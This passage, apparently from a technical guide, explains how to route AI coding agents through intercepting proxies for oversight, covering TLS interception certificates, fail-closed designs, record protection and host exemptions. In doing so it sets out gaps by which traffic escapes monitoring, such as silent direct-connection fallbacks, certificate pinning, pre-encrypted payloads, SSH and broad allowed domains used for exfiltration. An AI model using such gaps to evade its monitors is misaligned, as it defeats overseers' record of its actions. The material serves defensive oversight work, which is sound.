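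The Foundry policy has two modes. In Audit mode, an operator observes the agent's calls to learn which destinations it needs. In Enforced mode, the platform blocks calls to all other destinations. Imam's example sets the wider safety policy to "Blocking" and the default network action to "Deny" but leaves the network mode on "Audit", so someone who saw only the first two values could think the platform was already blocking calls. Microsoft does not intend the preview for production use.

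Codex's settings allow a similar mistake. Commands have no network access by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, if a developer turns access on but leaves the proxy off, commands get unrestricted direct access. Turning on the proxy without turning on network access does nothing. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) turns on the proxy, allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Approval lets an agent reach new sites without a permanent change to the list of allowed domains, but a person or another model has to judge the request.

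### Testing the route before the agent starts

None of these configurations proves that the route works. A short acceptance test does, and it should run inside the sandbox, under the agent's own user account, before the agent starts:

1. Request a page from an allowed host. The request must succeed, and the proxy's log must contain it.
2. Request a page from a host that the policy forbids. The request must fail, and the log must contain the refusal.

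The log entries matter as much as the results. If the allowed request succeeds but does not appear in the log, it probably left by another route. If the forbidden request fails without a log entry, a broken network or a server outage may have stopped it, and the policy may not be working at all. The guardscope researchers required a logged refusal before each run for much the same reason.

The test should send the forbidden request twice, once through the proxy to check the proxy's list and once ignoring the proxy settings to check the firewall. INNOQ's developer ran the second version. A blocked direct connection never reaches the proxy, so the firewall has to record it, which requires a rule that logs dropped traffic. A Foundry policy still in Audit mode should fail this test, since the forbidden call would go through.

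One program may follow the proxy settings when others don't, so it is worth repeating the allowed request with the package manager, the version-control program and each MCP server. Vaughan recommends testing MCP connections and plugin installations in particular, because these failed most often in older versions of Codex. Codex and Claude Code each have a command that displays the current proxy settings, which helps with troubleshooting but cannot show whether traffic can bypass the proxy.

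The test has to run every time, because local firewall settings can fail silently. INNOQ's rules disappeared when the virtual machine restarted. Making them permanent caused a conflict with Docker, whose own rules have to load first, so the developer wrote a small service to load INNOQ's rules after Docker starts. InsiderLLM reports that a Linux service setting meant to cut off the network let everything through when an ordinary user's service applied it. Another rule was supposed to restrict only the agent's account, but it refused the last packets of every other user's connections, which a test of the agent alone would have missed.

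### Stopping or continuing when the proxy fails

When the proxy is the only exit and it crashes, the agent loses its model and stops. The operator loses time and may find a task half finished, but the agent does nothing unrecorded over the network in the meantime. (A command that was already running can still change local files.)

With proxy settings alone, some failures block an agent's requests, while others let it connect directly. The Claude desktop app accepts either a fixed proxy address or a PAC script, a small program that chooses a proxy for each destination. According to Anthropic, requests fail if the fixed proxy is unreachable, but the app and its agent connect directly if they cannot download the script. By Vaughan's account, Codex also connects directly if the operating system's proxy settings give no usable answer and no proxy variables are set. When either agent connects directly,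 it keeps working as usual, and the only sign is a gap in the proxy's log, which may go unread.

INNOQ's developer tried a colleague's suggestion to cut off the whole network if the firewall rules failed to load, but this made the virtual machine unusable because its management tool also needed the network. The developer settled for a flashing warning in the command prompt. That may be adequate when somebody is at the keyboard, but the same developer leaves agents to work on long tasks unsupervised, with nobody there to read the warning. A better compromise would be to leave the network up and refuse to launch the harness until the acceptance test passes.

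For an unattended agent, stopping is the safer default. Continuing makes more sense when the proxy only collects statistics and an interruption would do more harm than the missing records.

A detector can also fail while the proxy keeps running, and the operator has to decide separately how to handle that. Codex has an optional reviewer, a second model that judges actions needing approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, the action does not run if the reviewer times out or returns something unreadable. Similarly, a proxy that waits for a detector's result before releasing a model response could withhold the response if the detector fails.

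Partial failures are harder to notice than crashes. simedw found that when a connection to the model provider broke partway through a response, the proxy closed its side and the agent's software waited for data that never came. The proxy now sends an explicit error before closing. Connections could also die without any signal, and Linux by default takes about two hours to detect this, if it checks at all. With shorter intervals between checks, the proxy detects a dead connection within seconds.

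## Decrypting traffic and limiting who trusts the proxy's certificate

When the proxy is the agent's only route to the network, it receives all of the agent's traffic, but most of that traffic is encrypted. To decrypt it, the operator has to add the interception CA to the trust stores of the agent's programs. Anyone who obtains the CA's private key can then impersonate servers to those programs, so the operator should decide early which programs will trust the CA and keep the number small.

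Some operators don't need a CA. A reverse proxy receives the model traffic without one, and so does a sensor that reads messages from a program's encryption library. But a network proxy that has to read tool traffic needs one.

### From connection request to readable text

mitmproxy is a free intercepting proxy whose documentation sets out the procedure in detail. When Claude Code sends a request to api.anthropic.com through such a proxy, the following happens:

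1. The harness sends a CONNECT request with the server's name and port. The proxy replies that the connection is open, although it has not contacted the server yet.
2. The harness starts TLS. The proxy reads the server's name from the first message and pauses the exchange.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real server, gives the same name and receives the real certificate. It should check this certificate as strictly as the harness would have done.
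4. The proxy copies the names in the real certificate into a new certificate and signs it with the interception CA's private key.
5. The proxy resumes the paused exchange and presents the substitute. If the interception CA is in the harness's trust store, the substitute passes the usual checks and the connection goes ahead.
6. The harness sends its request, including the developer's access token. The proxy decrypts the request, records it, encrypts it again and sends it to the real server. The response returns the same way.

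A proxy that skipped steps 2 and 3 would often produce the wrong certificate. A CONNECT request may give only an IP address, and a server that receives no hostname may return a default certificate for some other site. One certificate can also cover several names, so mitmproxy copies them all.

A program that ignores its proxy settings never sends a CONNECT request. The firewall can redirect the program's connections to the proxy instead of dropping them. The proxy then looks up the original destination in the firewall's records and continues from step 2. The program still has to accept the substitute certificate.

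Interception also changes who checks the real server's certificate. Normally the harness does, but with a proxy in between, the harness checks only the proxy's substitute certificate. If the proxy accepts a forged certificate in step 3, step 5 will not reveal it.

### Which programs accept the CA

The trust scope of an interception CA is the set of programs, users and machines that accept it, and the server names it may issue certificates for. Unless the operator restricts the names, it may issue certificates for any server. The table compares five places to add the CA. Its second column assumes that the traffic reaches the proxy.

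| Where the operator adds the CA | What the proxy can decrypt | What still fails | Whom a thief of the key could deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process, through an environment variable | That program's connections, and those of child programs that read the same variable | Child programs that use other settings, such as Git or Python | That program and those children |
| One container or virtual machine | Connections of programs inside that use its operating system's list | Programs inside with their own list, such as Java | Programs in the sandbox, while it exists |
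| One user account | Connections of programs that read that user's list | Programs that read only the machine's list or their own, and anything under another account | That user's programs, possibly including the browser |
| One whole machine | Connections of programs under any account that use the operating system's list | Programs with their own list, and containers, which have separate lists | Every user of the machine |
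| A company's laptops | The same, on every laptop | The same, plus machines the company doesn't manage | Every employee with such a laptop, on any network |

The walkthrough of Claude Code's traffic uses the narrowest scope, setting NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS only in the shell that launches Claude Code. This variable gives Node.js programs an extra certificate authority (CA) to accept. The walkthrough's claim that no other process on the system is affected is nearly right, but programs that Claude Code starts normally inherit its environment, so any Node.js program among them also accepts the CA. Git and Python scripts inherit the proxy's address but ignore the Node.js variable, so they connect to the proxy and then reject its certificate.

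Process-level trust therefore works well for watching model traffic but poorly for an agent that has to install packages through the same proxy. One remedy is to decrypt traffic to fewer hosts. LocalAI's *MITM proxy for Claude Code / Codex CLI* describes a proxy that decrypts only connections to hosts on the operator's list and forwards all others untouched. A package manager that connects to an unlisted host receives that host's real certificate and doesn't need to trust the proxy's CA.

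An operator who wants to decrypt everything has to configure each program separately. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* has separate instructions for curl, wget, Java, Firefox and Chrome on Linux, as well as for each operating system. Some settings replace a program's default list of trusted authorities instead of adding to it. If the program also connects to hosts that the proxy doesn't decrypt, the replacement file has to include the public authorities too.

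Harnesses also differ in where they look for trusted certificates. Codex first checks its own variable, CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE, then SSL_CERT_FILE, and otherwise uses the operating system's list. LocalAI's guide tells Codex users to set NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS, which is neither of those variables. Codex has also started its local MCP servers with a nearly empty environment, so they didn't receive the variables and rejected the proxy's certificates. The operator had to set the variables again for each server in Codex's configuration file.

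Cisco documents a similar case, in which the Claude Code extension for Visual Studio rejected a company's CA even though the operating system accepted it. Setting NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS solved the problem. Claude Code accepts the operating system's list by default, so Cisco may be describing an older version or a difference between the extension and the command-line program. Either way, an operator should test the exact program and version in use. Anthropic also documents two warnings for a damaged certificate file, one when Claude Code skips some of the certificates and one when it ignores the whole file.

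Limiting the CA to one user account is sensible when the agent has its own account. If the agent shares the developer's account, the programs the developer uses for banking and email may also trust the CA. For most purposes a container or virtual machine is better, because the operator can configure every program inside it at once and nobody uses it for anything else.

### Why switching off the check is worse

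When a program rejects the proxy's certificate, the quickest fix is an option that turns off certificate checking. The documentation for mitm, a Python proxy library, describes two options, which are adding its certificate to the user's keychain, which it does not recommend, or using a flag in the program that makes the request. For one test request on a developer's own machine, the flag may be the smaller risk because it applies only to that request, whereas the certificate would stay in the keychain and affect other programs.

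For an agent that runs for hours, installing an interception CA is much safer than turning off certificate checks. To impersonate a server to a program that accepts the CA, an attacker first has to steal the CA's key. If the program doesn't check certificates, the attacker only has to get between it and the server. *Not Your Average App* (2022), a study of Android browsers, tested for this by intercepting connections with a self-signed certificate that the phone did not accept, since a browser that doesn't validate certificates properly will accept arbitrary ones. An operator can test an agent's programs the same way, by presenting a certificate from an authority that nobody has installed and checking that each program refuses it.

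Turning off certificate checking also removes protection from connections that don't go through the proxy, whereas a program that accepts an extra CA still checks the server when it connects directly. If the setting that turns off checking is an environment variable, child programs can inherit it. A coding agent might also copy the setting into the project's own scripts, where it would remain after the sandbox is gone.

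An option to skip certificate checks is most dangerous on the proxy's connection to the real server. Only the proxy checks that server's certificate, so skipping the check removes that protection from every program behind the proxy.

### The same stolen key in a sandbox and on 2,000 laptops

Someone who copies the private key of an interception CA that may issue certificates for any server name can sign false certificates for any server. To read traffic, the thief must also get between a victim and the server. The key can't decrypt recordings of past sessions, because TLS encrypts those with other keys.

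In the narrow case, only the programs in one container trust the CA, and the container can reach the network only through the proxy. The thief could impersonate a package registry to those programs and supply a malicious package, or impersonate the model provider and read the prompts. Either attack requires a position between the container and the proxy, which usually means control of the host machine, and an intruder with that control has easier ways to interfere. Once the task ends and the operator deletes the container, no program trusts certificates signed with the stolen key.

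In the wide case, the same CA is in the operating system's trust store on 2,000 laptops. The thief can now make a certificate those laptops will accept for the company's login page, its code host or an employee's bank. It will work on any of the laptops whose traffic the thief can reach, for example over hotel Wi-Fi, even if the employee has never run a coding agent. The owner of the impersonated site will probably not notice. Site owners can search public logs for fraudulent certificates, but *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that those logs include only certificates that trace back to public authorities.

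To end the risk, the company has to remove the CA from every laptop, which is a lot harder than deleting one container. If 95% of the laptops receive the update on the first day, 100 still accept the thief's certificates, most likely the ones that seldom connect to the company's network.

Wider trust in the proxy's certificate makes theft of its key more damaging, but not necessarily more likely, because a large company may guard its key far better than a developer does, perhaps in dedicated hardware.

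Superfish, an advertising program preinstalled on many Lenovo laptops, intercepted web traffic. Every installation used the same root certificate, and the certificate's private key could be extracted (Böck, 2015). Anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could therefore impersonate websites to all the others. mitmproxy avoids this by creating a different CA for each installation. A team that creates a CA once and puts its private key in a shared container image would recreate the problem.

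### Limiting what a thief could do with the key

The simplest protection is a new CA for each session. mitmproxy creates a CA whenever its configuration directory doesn't contain one, so a launch script can start the proxy with an empty directory, copy the new public certificate into the sandbox and then start the harness. The order matters because Node programs read their extra certificates at startup. When the session ends, the script deletes the private key.

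A short validity period for the proxy's certificate helps if the script fails to clean up. Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone (2024) report in *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* that the certificates of interception products may be valid for around ten years. They also warn that a product's CA stays in the trust store after the product stops working, for instance when its licence expires.

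LocalAI's proxy keeps the same CA across restarts and has no built-in way to replace it. To replace it, the operator deletes the CA files and gives the new certificate to every client, which is quick for one sandbox but a substantial job for a fleet.

#### Keeping the key away from the agent

By default, mitmproxy stores its CA, including the private key, in the home directory of the user who runs it. The walkthrough runs the proxy and Claude Code on the same machine and points Claude Code to the public certificate in that directory. This is fine for debugging a tool the developer trusts but poor for oversight, because an agent running under the same account may be able to read the key. LocalAI allows only the account that owns its key file to access it, which has the same weakness if the agent uses that account.

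The proxy should therefore run under a different account, or preferably outside the sandbox, and only the public certificate should go into the sandbox. The private key must stay out of the project's files. Ferry and Valadon (2026) extracted 945,560 different leaked private keys, dating back to 2021, from a dataset from the security company GitGuardian. These were keys of many kinds, but they show how often private keys end up where they shouldn't.

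LocalAI's guide calls the CA's private key "the master credential" and says that installing the CA grants trust only for traffic that flows through the proxy. That is true only while nobody else has the key, because a client checks a certificate's signature, which doesn't show which machine produced the certificate.

#### Limiting the server names

A name constraint is a field in a CA's certificate that limits the server names the CA can issue valid certificates for. If the constraint allows only anthropic.com and its subdomains, someone who steals the CA's private key can't use it to impersonate a bank to clients that enforce the constraint.

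Operators usually add the proxy's CA to the trust store as a root certificate, and the internet standard for certificates lets clients ignore a name constraint in a root. If the constraint is instead in the certificate of an intermediate CA, which is a CA whose certificate another CA has signed, the client must apply the constraint or reject the certificate. The operator can therefore create a root CA, use it to sign one constrained intermediate CA, delete the root's private key, and give the proxy only the intermediate's key. Because software has bugs, the operator should also sign a certificate for a name the constraint forbids and confirm that each of the agent's programs rejects it.

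If a proxy decrypts only one or two hosts, the operator can limit what a stolen key exposes even further, without relying on name constraints. mitmproxy can use a supplied certificate for a given domain instead of generating its own. The operator can create a CA, sign one certificate for api.anthropic.com, delete the CA's key and give the proxy only that certificate and its private key. A thief who takes everything on the proxy could then impersonate only that server.

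Neither method suits a proxy that has to decrypt traffic to whatever sites the agent visits, because the operator would need to know the names in advance. In that case, the operator has to limit the risk mainly with a short-lived CA and a small sandbox. A constraint can still exclude particular names, such as the company's login servers.

### How careless interception has weakened connections

Interception products have a poor record of protecting the connections they take over. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) examined nearly eight billion TLS connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites. Browsers name themselves in their web requests, and each browser's opening TLS message has a characteristic set of features. The researchers inferred that a connection had been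 intercepted when these features didn't match the named browser. For Firefox's update servers, they compared the opening message with those of the Firefox versions known to use the servers.

They used this method to find interception in 4.0% of the Firefox connections, 6.2% of the shopping connections and 10.9% of Cloudflare's connections in the United States. They then graded the encryption that each side offered. Interception had made 97% of the intercepted Firefox connections, 32% of the intercepted shopping connections and 54% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections less secure. It made connections from some older browsers more secure, because the proxy's encryption was newer than theirs.

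Durumeric and colleagues also tested the products directly. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate proxies exposed connections to known attacks, and five had severe flaws. Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway did not validate server certificates at all. Of 20 antivirus and other products that run on the user's machine, 18 made connections less secure. Some manufacturers shipped encryption libraries that were years out of date, while others wrote their own TLS code and made mistakes.

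These results are about ten years old, so they don't show how secure current proxies are. But the causes could easily recur in any proxy that its operator installs and then forgets to update. In November 2019, the US National Security Agency published an advisory on managing the risks of TLS inspection, and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, encouraged administrators to review it (*NSA Releases Cyber Advisory*, 2019).

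Newer measurements are narrower. Dong and colleagues studied traffic on one university's network from September 2020 to August 2021 and identified 80 issuers of interception certificates, which together accounted for 42.75 million connections. Security and network companies issued the certificates for nearly 95% of those connections, so the security of this traffic depended heavily on the quality of a few vendors' code, which the study did not assess.

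Berbecaru and colleagues tested how two proxies and two antivirus products, in versions from 2022, check certificates. They designed 49 server certificates and chains, most of them faulty or unusual. The two proxies, the widely used mitmproxy and Squid, refused certificates that were self-signed, came from an unknown authority, carried the wrong name or were not yet valid. Both accepted a certificate that its issuer had revoked, which an issuer may do after somebody steals the server's key. Many ordinary clients also skip the revocation check, so these proxies may have been no worse than the programs behind them.

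Kaspersky's antivirus product responded to many bad certificates, including self-signed ones, by showing a warning and continuing the connection. A person at a browser might act on the warning, but nobody is there to read it when an agent runs unattended, so a proxy for agents has to refuse the connection.

An operator needs no special equipment to test whether the proxy hides faulty certificates. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a browser check that loads pages from badssl.com, a site with deliberately faulty certificates, and warns that an intercepting proxy might replace a faulty certificate with one that the browser accepts. To test for this, the operator requests the pages with expired, self-signed and wrongly named certificates from inside the sandbox. Each request should fail. The egress policy has to allow the site during the test, because otherwise it will block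 the requests whether or not the proxy checks certificates.

The interception CA belongs in the sandbox's trust store but not in the proxy's. LocalAI's proxy checks real servers against the trust store of the machine it runs on. If the operator has also added the interception CA to that store, anyone who steals the CA's private key can impersonate real servers to the proxy. The proxy's connection to those servers crosses the public internet, where an attacker has many more places to intercept traffic than inside a sandbox.

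### The proxy as a holder of secrets

Even a proxy that checks every certificate correctly can read the project's source code, the developer's prompts and any credentials that cross the network. It can also change what it relays. mitmproxy's *Introduction* lists saving whole conversations and modifying requests and responses on the fly as features. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder who takes over the proxy, could both read and change the traffic.

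Xie and colleagues describe what such an operator could do to a coding agent through an API router. The router could rewrite a command outright, or replace the package name in an install command with that of a malicious lookalike. A list of permitted domains wouldn't catch the replacement, because the download would still come from the usual registry. The router could also change responses only under certain conditions, so that an auditor who sends a limited number of test requests finds nothing wrong. The agent can't tell from a response whether the router has changed it.

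Researchers have proposed variants of TLS that would let a proxy read a message but not change it, or read only part of it. The software at both ends would have to support these variants, so an operator can't simply turn them on for an existing harness and provider.

#### A relay in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose a router called AEGIS that hides the readable text from its operator. The part that handles the text runs in an enclave, a region of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs a statement containing that fingerprint.

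Before using the router, the client rebuilds the published source code and checks that the result matches the expected fingerprint. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's machine verifies the signed statement and sends nothing until the check succeeds. The enclave forwards requests and responses unchanged, and only to destinations fixed in its code. The rest of the router runs outside the enclave, handles accounts and billing, and receives token counts but no text.

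Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack that all succeeded on an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked every one. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 for the same relay outside an enclave. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request, and starting a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. A developer would be unlikely to notice these delays, since a model call took about a second and the coding requests described earlier were around 100 KB.

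The code that handles the text is only 851 lines long, so it is practical to review. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but operators intercept agents' traffic because the agents may misbehave, so they shouldn't rely on agents alone to audit the interceptor.

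With AEGIS, the host can still see the size and timing of messages. The design does not cover attacks on the enclave hardware, and the attestation identifies the code without proving that the code is good. AEGIS also does nothing about harmful tool calls that the model itself produces, since it forwards the provider's response unchanged.

The relay's main drawback for oversight is that it does not log the content of messages. It protects developers from the router's operator, but an overseer wants a record of what the agent did. An operator could try to provide both by putting a recorder inside the enclave and encrypting its output for named reviewers. Developers could then verify that the proxy records their traffic without altering it. Xie and colleagues did not build such a version, and it would add code to audit.

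### Protecting the captured records

A stored capture can do more damage than brief access to the proxy because it holds all the recorded traffic in one place. The walkthrough keeps the decrypted transcript, which contains a working access token, out of version control and tells readers to delete it when they have finished. An organisation that needs the records for oversight can't delete them straight away, so it needs rules for what to store, how long to keep it and who may read it.

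The proxy should remove access tokens and login cookies before it writes anything to disk. It can replace each one with a keyed fingerprint, so a reviewer can tell that two requests used the same token without learning the token. If the proxy swaps placeholder credentials for real ones, as the system at V7 does, it should record the request before the swap.

Secrets inside prompts and tool results are harder to remove. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so a password that the agent reads early in a session can appear in many later requests, and the proxy has to redact every copy. Redaction should also come after detection, because a detector can't recognise a leaked key that the proxy has already blanked out. The record can then include the key's type, its fingerprint and where it was sent.

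Redacting the live traffic is a separate decision. LocalAI's proxy masks personal data in prompts before they reach the provider and in responses before they reach the developer. This protects the data from the provider, which redacting the stored copy can't do, but it also changes the text the agent works with. Xie and colleagues chose to relay messages unchanged because a coding agent depends on the exact content of its tool calls, and a masked value in a command could make the command fail or do something else. When a request contains credentials, blocking it is usually safer than letting the agent continue with altered text.

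LocalAI redacts requests on only two paths, the ones for Anthropic's Messages interface and OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. It forwards all other requests unchanged, including those to OpenAI's newer Responses interface, which Codex normally uses. An operator should therefore also send a fake, correctly formatted personal detail through each harness and confirm that the proxy masks it.

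How long to keep the records depends on how quickly the organisation expects to notice an incident. Full message bodies are the most dangerous records to keep and soon take up a lot of storage. A reasonable starting point is to keep them for 30 days and keep a smaller record of times, destinations, tool names and alerts for a year. If an alert leads to an investigation, reviewers can keep the bodies from that session longer.

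The agent should have no access to the records, and the people who run the proxy don't need to read them either. The proxy can encrypt each record with a public key, and the matching private key can be kept on a different machine. An intruder on the proxy could then read current traffic but not last month's. Reviewers should give a reason for opening a record, and the system should log each time they open one. If an unauthorized person gets a record containing a live token, the owner has to replace the token, because deleting the file doesn't invalidate it.

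Reviewers will often want to search the records with a language model. Unless that model runs on their own machines, this sends the captured material to a provider again, possibly not the one the developer chose. Reviewers should redact the records first and give the model only the sessions needed for the search.

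## Handling connections the proxy cannot read

An intercepting proxy cannot read some connections even after the operator has installed its certificate authority in the sandbox. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, some don't use HTTPS, and some encrypt their data before sending it. The operator can fix the program, forward the traffic unread, or block it. The right choice depends on the cause, which the proxy's records usually narrow down.

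### Six causes and the traces they leave

| Cause | What the proxy's record contains | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program has its own trust store | The server's name and a certificate error, but no request | Add the interception CA to that program's settings |
| The program pins certificates | The same | Exempt the host, or do without the program |
| The server requires a client certificate | A good connection from the program and a refusal from the server | Exempt the host, or give the proxy the client's key |
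| The protocol is not HTTP | An address, a port and byte counts, sometimes with a name | Switch to HTTPS, or allow that one destination |
| The program encrypts content before sending it | An ordinary decrypted request with an unreadable body | Check the destination, the size and the command that made the file |
| The client encrypts the server's name | A name that many sites share, sometimes followed by a second attempt | Leave name lookups to the proxy |

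With certificate pinning, a client accepts only certificates or authorities fixed in advance, even if the trust store accepts others. The resulting failure leaves the same trace as a missing CA. In both cases, the client names the server, receives the proxy's substitute certificate and ends the connection before sending a request. Some clients report an error first, while others close the connection without one, which looks like a network fault.

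To tell whether a program pins certificates or just doesn't trust the proxy's CA, the operator can request the same host from the same sandbox with a program that already accepts the CA. If that works, the operator adds the CA to the failing program's own settings and tries again. If the program still refuses the connection, it probably pins certificates.

In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, an agent's documentation search failed because an MCP tool rejected a self-signed certificate. Docker's *Troubleshooting* explains that containers started inside a sandbox have their own trust stores and don't inherit the sandbox's certificates, which is a likely cause of the failure. The agent's web search still worked, and the user concluded that the network policy was working. This was weak evidence because the search may have run on the provider's servers, as Anthropic's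 does. In that case, its success showed only that the harness could reach its model.

Some servers, mostly inside companies, require the client to present a certificate too. The proxy doesn't have the private key for that certificate, so the program can connect to the proxy, but the proxy can't connect to the server. The operator could copy the key to the proxy, but then the proxy would store one more secret. If the company runs the server, forwarding the traffic unread is often better, because the server can log the requests itself.

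SSH, which developers often use to push code, has its own encryption and identifies servers by their keys, so an interception CA has no effect on it. An SSH connection may not include a server name for the proxy to read. Docker's current sandbox tool recovers the name from the sandbox's earlier lookup, if there was one. Docker suggests using HTTPS addresses for Git instead, which lets a decrypting proxy read the push.

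Switching matters because an SSH connection can give the agent the developer's access. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the private keys stay on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can ask the host's key manager to authenticate with them. If the operator allows SSH to a code host, the agent may be able to do anything there that the developer's key permits, and the proxy cannot read any of it.

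The proxy described in LangChain's *sandbox auth proxy* applies its access rules to every outgoing TCP connection but forwards PostgreSQL, Redis and SSH traffic unchanged.

Content that a program encrypts before sending is easy to overlook because the proxy's statistics count it as decrypted. Examples include Codex's encrypted reasoning and password-protected archives. A detector can flag bodies that look random, but compressed files and images look random too. The model traffic may help more, since it may contain the command that created the archive.

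Encrypted Client Hello, the TLS extension that hides the server's name, splits the client's opening message in two. The readable outer part contains a name that many sites on the same service may share, and the encrypted inner part contains the real one. An explicit proxy still gets the destination from the client's CONNECT request. But when a firewall redirects the connection to the proxy, the proxy may have only the shared name and could apply the wrong rule.

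A proxy that decrypts the connection but doesn't support the extension presents a certificate for the shared name. Under the specification by Rescorla and colleagues, a client that accepts this certificate can retry without the extension, which reveals the real name. If the proxy only forwards the connection, it never gets the real name. Clients normally get the extension's key through a name lookup, so a sandbox that leaves lookups to the proxy avoids most of these problems.

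### Which programs pin certificates

The main harnesses don't seem to pin certificates. LocalAI states that neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI does so today, and warns that an update could change this. The vendors' documentation supports the claim, because it describes settings in both harnesses for adding a certificate authority, which would be useless for pinned connections.

Git, npm and pip also let users add their own certificate authorities, so an ordinary installation of these tools should work behind a proxy. Certificate pinning is more likely in more specialised programs. *Proxy Mode*, the documentation of a sandbox tool for coding agents, gives some cloud development kits and security-focused applications as examples.

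This evidence names only two harnesses, so an operator should run each new version of a harness behind the proxy before anyone depends on it, and check that the proxy decrypts a model request. LocalAI suggests treating a sudden refusal of the proxy's certificate as the sign that a harness has begun to pin certificates.

Any program can pin certificates, including one the agent has just written, so no list of pinning programs can be complete. If the proxy forwarded a connection unread whenever a program rejected its certificate, any program could avoid inspection by rejecting it. The connection should fail instead, and a person should decide whether to exempt the host.

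### Deciding which hosts to exempt

A pass-through host is a destination whose connections the proxy forwards without decrypting. Operators exempt hosts because decryption breaks a program, the traffic is private, a law restricts reading it, or decrypting it takes too much computing power.

Privacy and legal exemptions mostly come from proxies that inspect people's traffic. An employer may exempt banks and health services so that it doesn't read its staff's private business. An agent in its own sandbox has no private business, so copying the company's standard exemption list to its proxy creates gaps in the record for little benefit. The agent may still handle customers' personal data, but careful rules on what the proxy stores are often a better way to protect that data than an exemption.

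Load is also a weak reason for an exemption. A proxy can decrypt a large download and store only its address, its size and a fingerprint of the file, which takes some processing but very little storage. Breakage is therefore the reason most likely to justify an exemption for an agent, but the operator should first check whether the program merely lacks the proxy's CA certificate.

For a pass-through host, the proxy can still record the server's name, the timing and the volume of data. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for malicious MCP tools in network traffic. The system builds its record from name lookups, connection openings and packet details, which all remain available under encryption, and adds decrypted web requests where it has them.

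For a connection it cannot read, the proxy keeps a limited record, which can raise suspicion but not confirm it or rule it out. If an agent that usually sends a code host 200 KB suddenly sends 400 MB, somebody should find out why, using evidence from outside the proxy's record.

An exemption can also put a secret at risk. Docker's *Network policies* warns that the proxy can't add credentials to the connections it forwards unread. If the exempt service requires a login, the operator may have to put the real password or key inside the sandbox, where the agent can read it.

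Exemptions should be as narrow as possible. Docker's older sandbox tool allowed exemptions for both host names and ranges of network addresses. Exempting a range is riskier, because a cloud company's addresses can serve many unrelated customers, and those customers may change over time.

### Three ways to design the exemptions

The proxy in Docker's older tool decrypts traffic to every host except those on a bypass list, while LocalAI's proxy decrypts traffic only to the hosts on its list. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) describes a "limited" mode in which the proxy for commands that Codex runs refuses any HTTPS connection it can't inspect. The designs differ most in situations the operator didn't plan for.

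| Proxy | Traffic to a host nobody thought about | A program that rejects the proxy's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's older tool | The proxy decrypts it | The program fails until the operator exempts the host |
| LocalAI | The proxy forwards it unread | The program fails only on listed hosts |
| Codex's command proxy, in limited mode | The proxy blocks it | The program fails |

Mistakes in LocalAI's design are the hardest to notice. If a harness update moves some model requests to a new server name, the agent keeps working, but those requests drop out of the record. Docker's older design would decrypt traffic to the new server automatically. Its mistakes typically break a program, which somebody will report.

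LocalAI's approach suits an operator who wants to record only model traffic and has another control for the rest. It also keeps the CA's trust scope small. The operator should watch the number of decrypted model requests, since a sudden drop while agents are busy could mean a host is missing from the list.

Docker has replaced the older tool with a separate program called sbx, whose design is harder to classify. The sbx log records each connection's route. The proxy decrypts connections on the "forward" route but not on the "forward-bypass" or "transparent" routes. In the sample log in Docker's *Monitoring policies*, requests to the model provider take the forward route and requests to the npm package registry take forward-bypass. This suggests sbx leaves some ordinary downloads encrypted.

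A program can also take the transparent route because nobody configured it to use the proxy, as can happen with a process in a container inside the sandbox. The network policy still applies, so the program can reach only permitted destinations. But whether the proxy decrypts its traffic depends partly on the program's settings, so an operator who expects a full record should check the route column.

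Codex's limited mode is stricter. It allows only the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which web clients normally use to read data. The proxy can't check the method of an encrypted request, so it blocks HTTPS connections unless decryption is on, and it blocks all SOCKS5 connections. OpenAI added this behavior on February 24, 2026. One line in the accompanying documentation still says that the method check doesn't apply to HTTPS. That line is probably outdated, since it contradicts the description of the change and another passage in the same document, but a test request would show how a given version behaves.

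Neither protection is on by default. The proxy starts in "full" mode with decryption off, so it checks only the destinations of HTTPS connections. If an operator turns on limited mode but forgets to turn on decryption, the proxy blocks all HTTPS connections, which is inconvenient but safe.

Limited mode is probably too strict for much coding work. For example, it would block cloning a project with Git over HTTPS, because cloning normally includes a POST request even though it only downloads data. Limited mode also can't guarantee that no data leaves, because even a read request sends some text to the server.

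A workable compromise is to refuse unknown destinations and decide for each known one whether to inspect the traffic or pass it through. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes rules under which the proxy decrypts connections to some endpoints and checks each request's method and path, forwards connections to others without inspecting them, and denies everything else. Each rule also names the programs that may use it, so the operator can exempt a host from inspection for the one tool that needs it and block the agent's other programs from reaching it.

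### Why an allowed host is not a safe host

A list of allowed hosts limits which servers the agent can contact, but not who receives the data. Many services that developers need accept uploads from anyone with an account, and an outsider's account is on the same server as the company's.

Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code's sandbox: "Allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can create paths for data exfiltration." The sandbox's default proxy relies on the server name that the client supplies, but the data may end up somewhere else. Anthropic advises operators who need stronger guarantees to supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

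Docker's *Policies* similarly warns that allowing github.com permits access to anything on the site, including other users' content. Broad patterns make the problem worse. Docker's default rules include *.googleapis.com, which Docker notes covers many services beyond AI models. An operator who accepted the defaults to let an agent reach a model would also have given it access to those other services.

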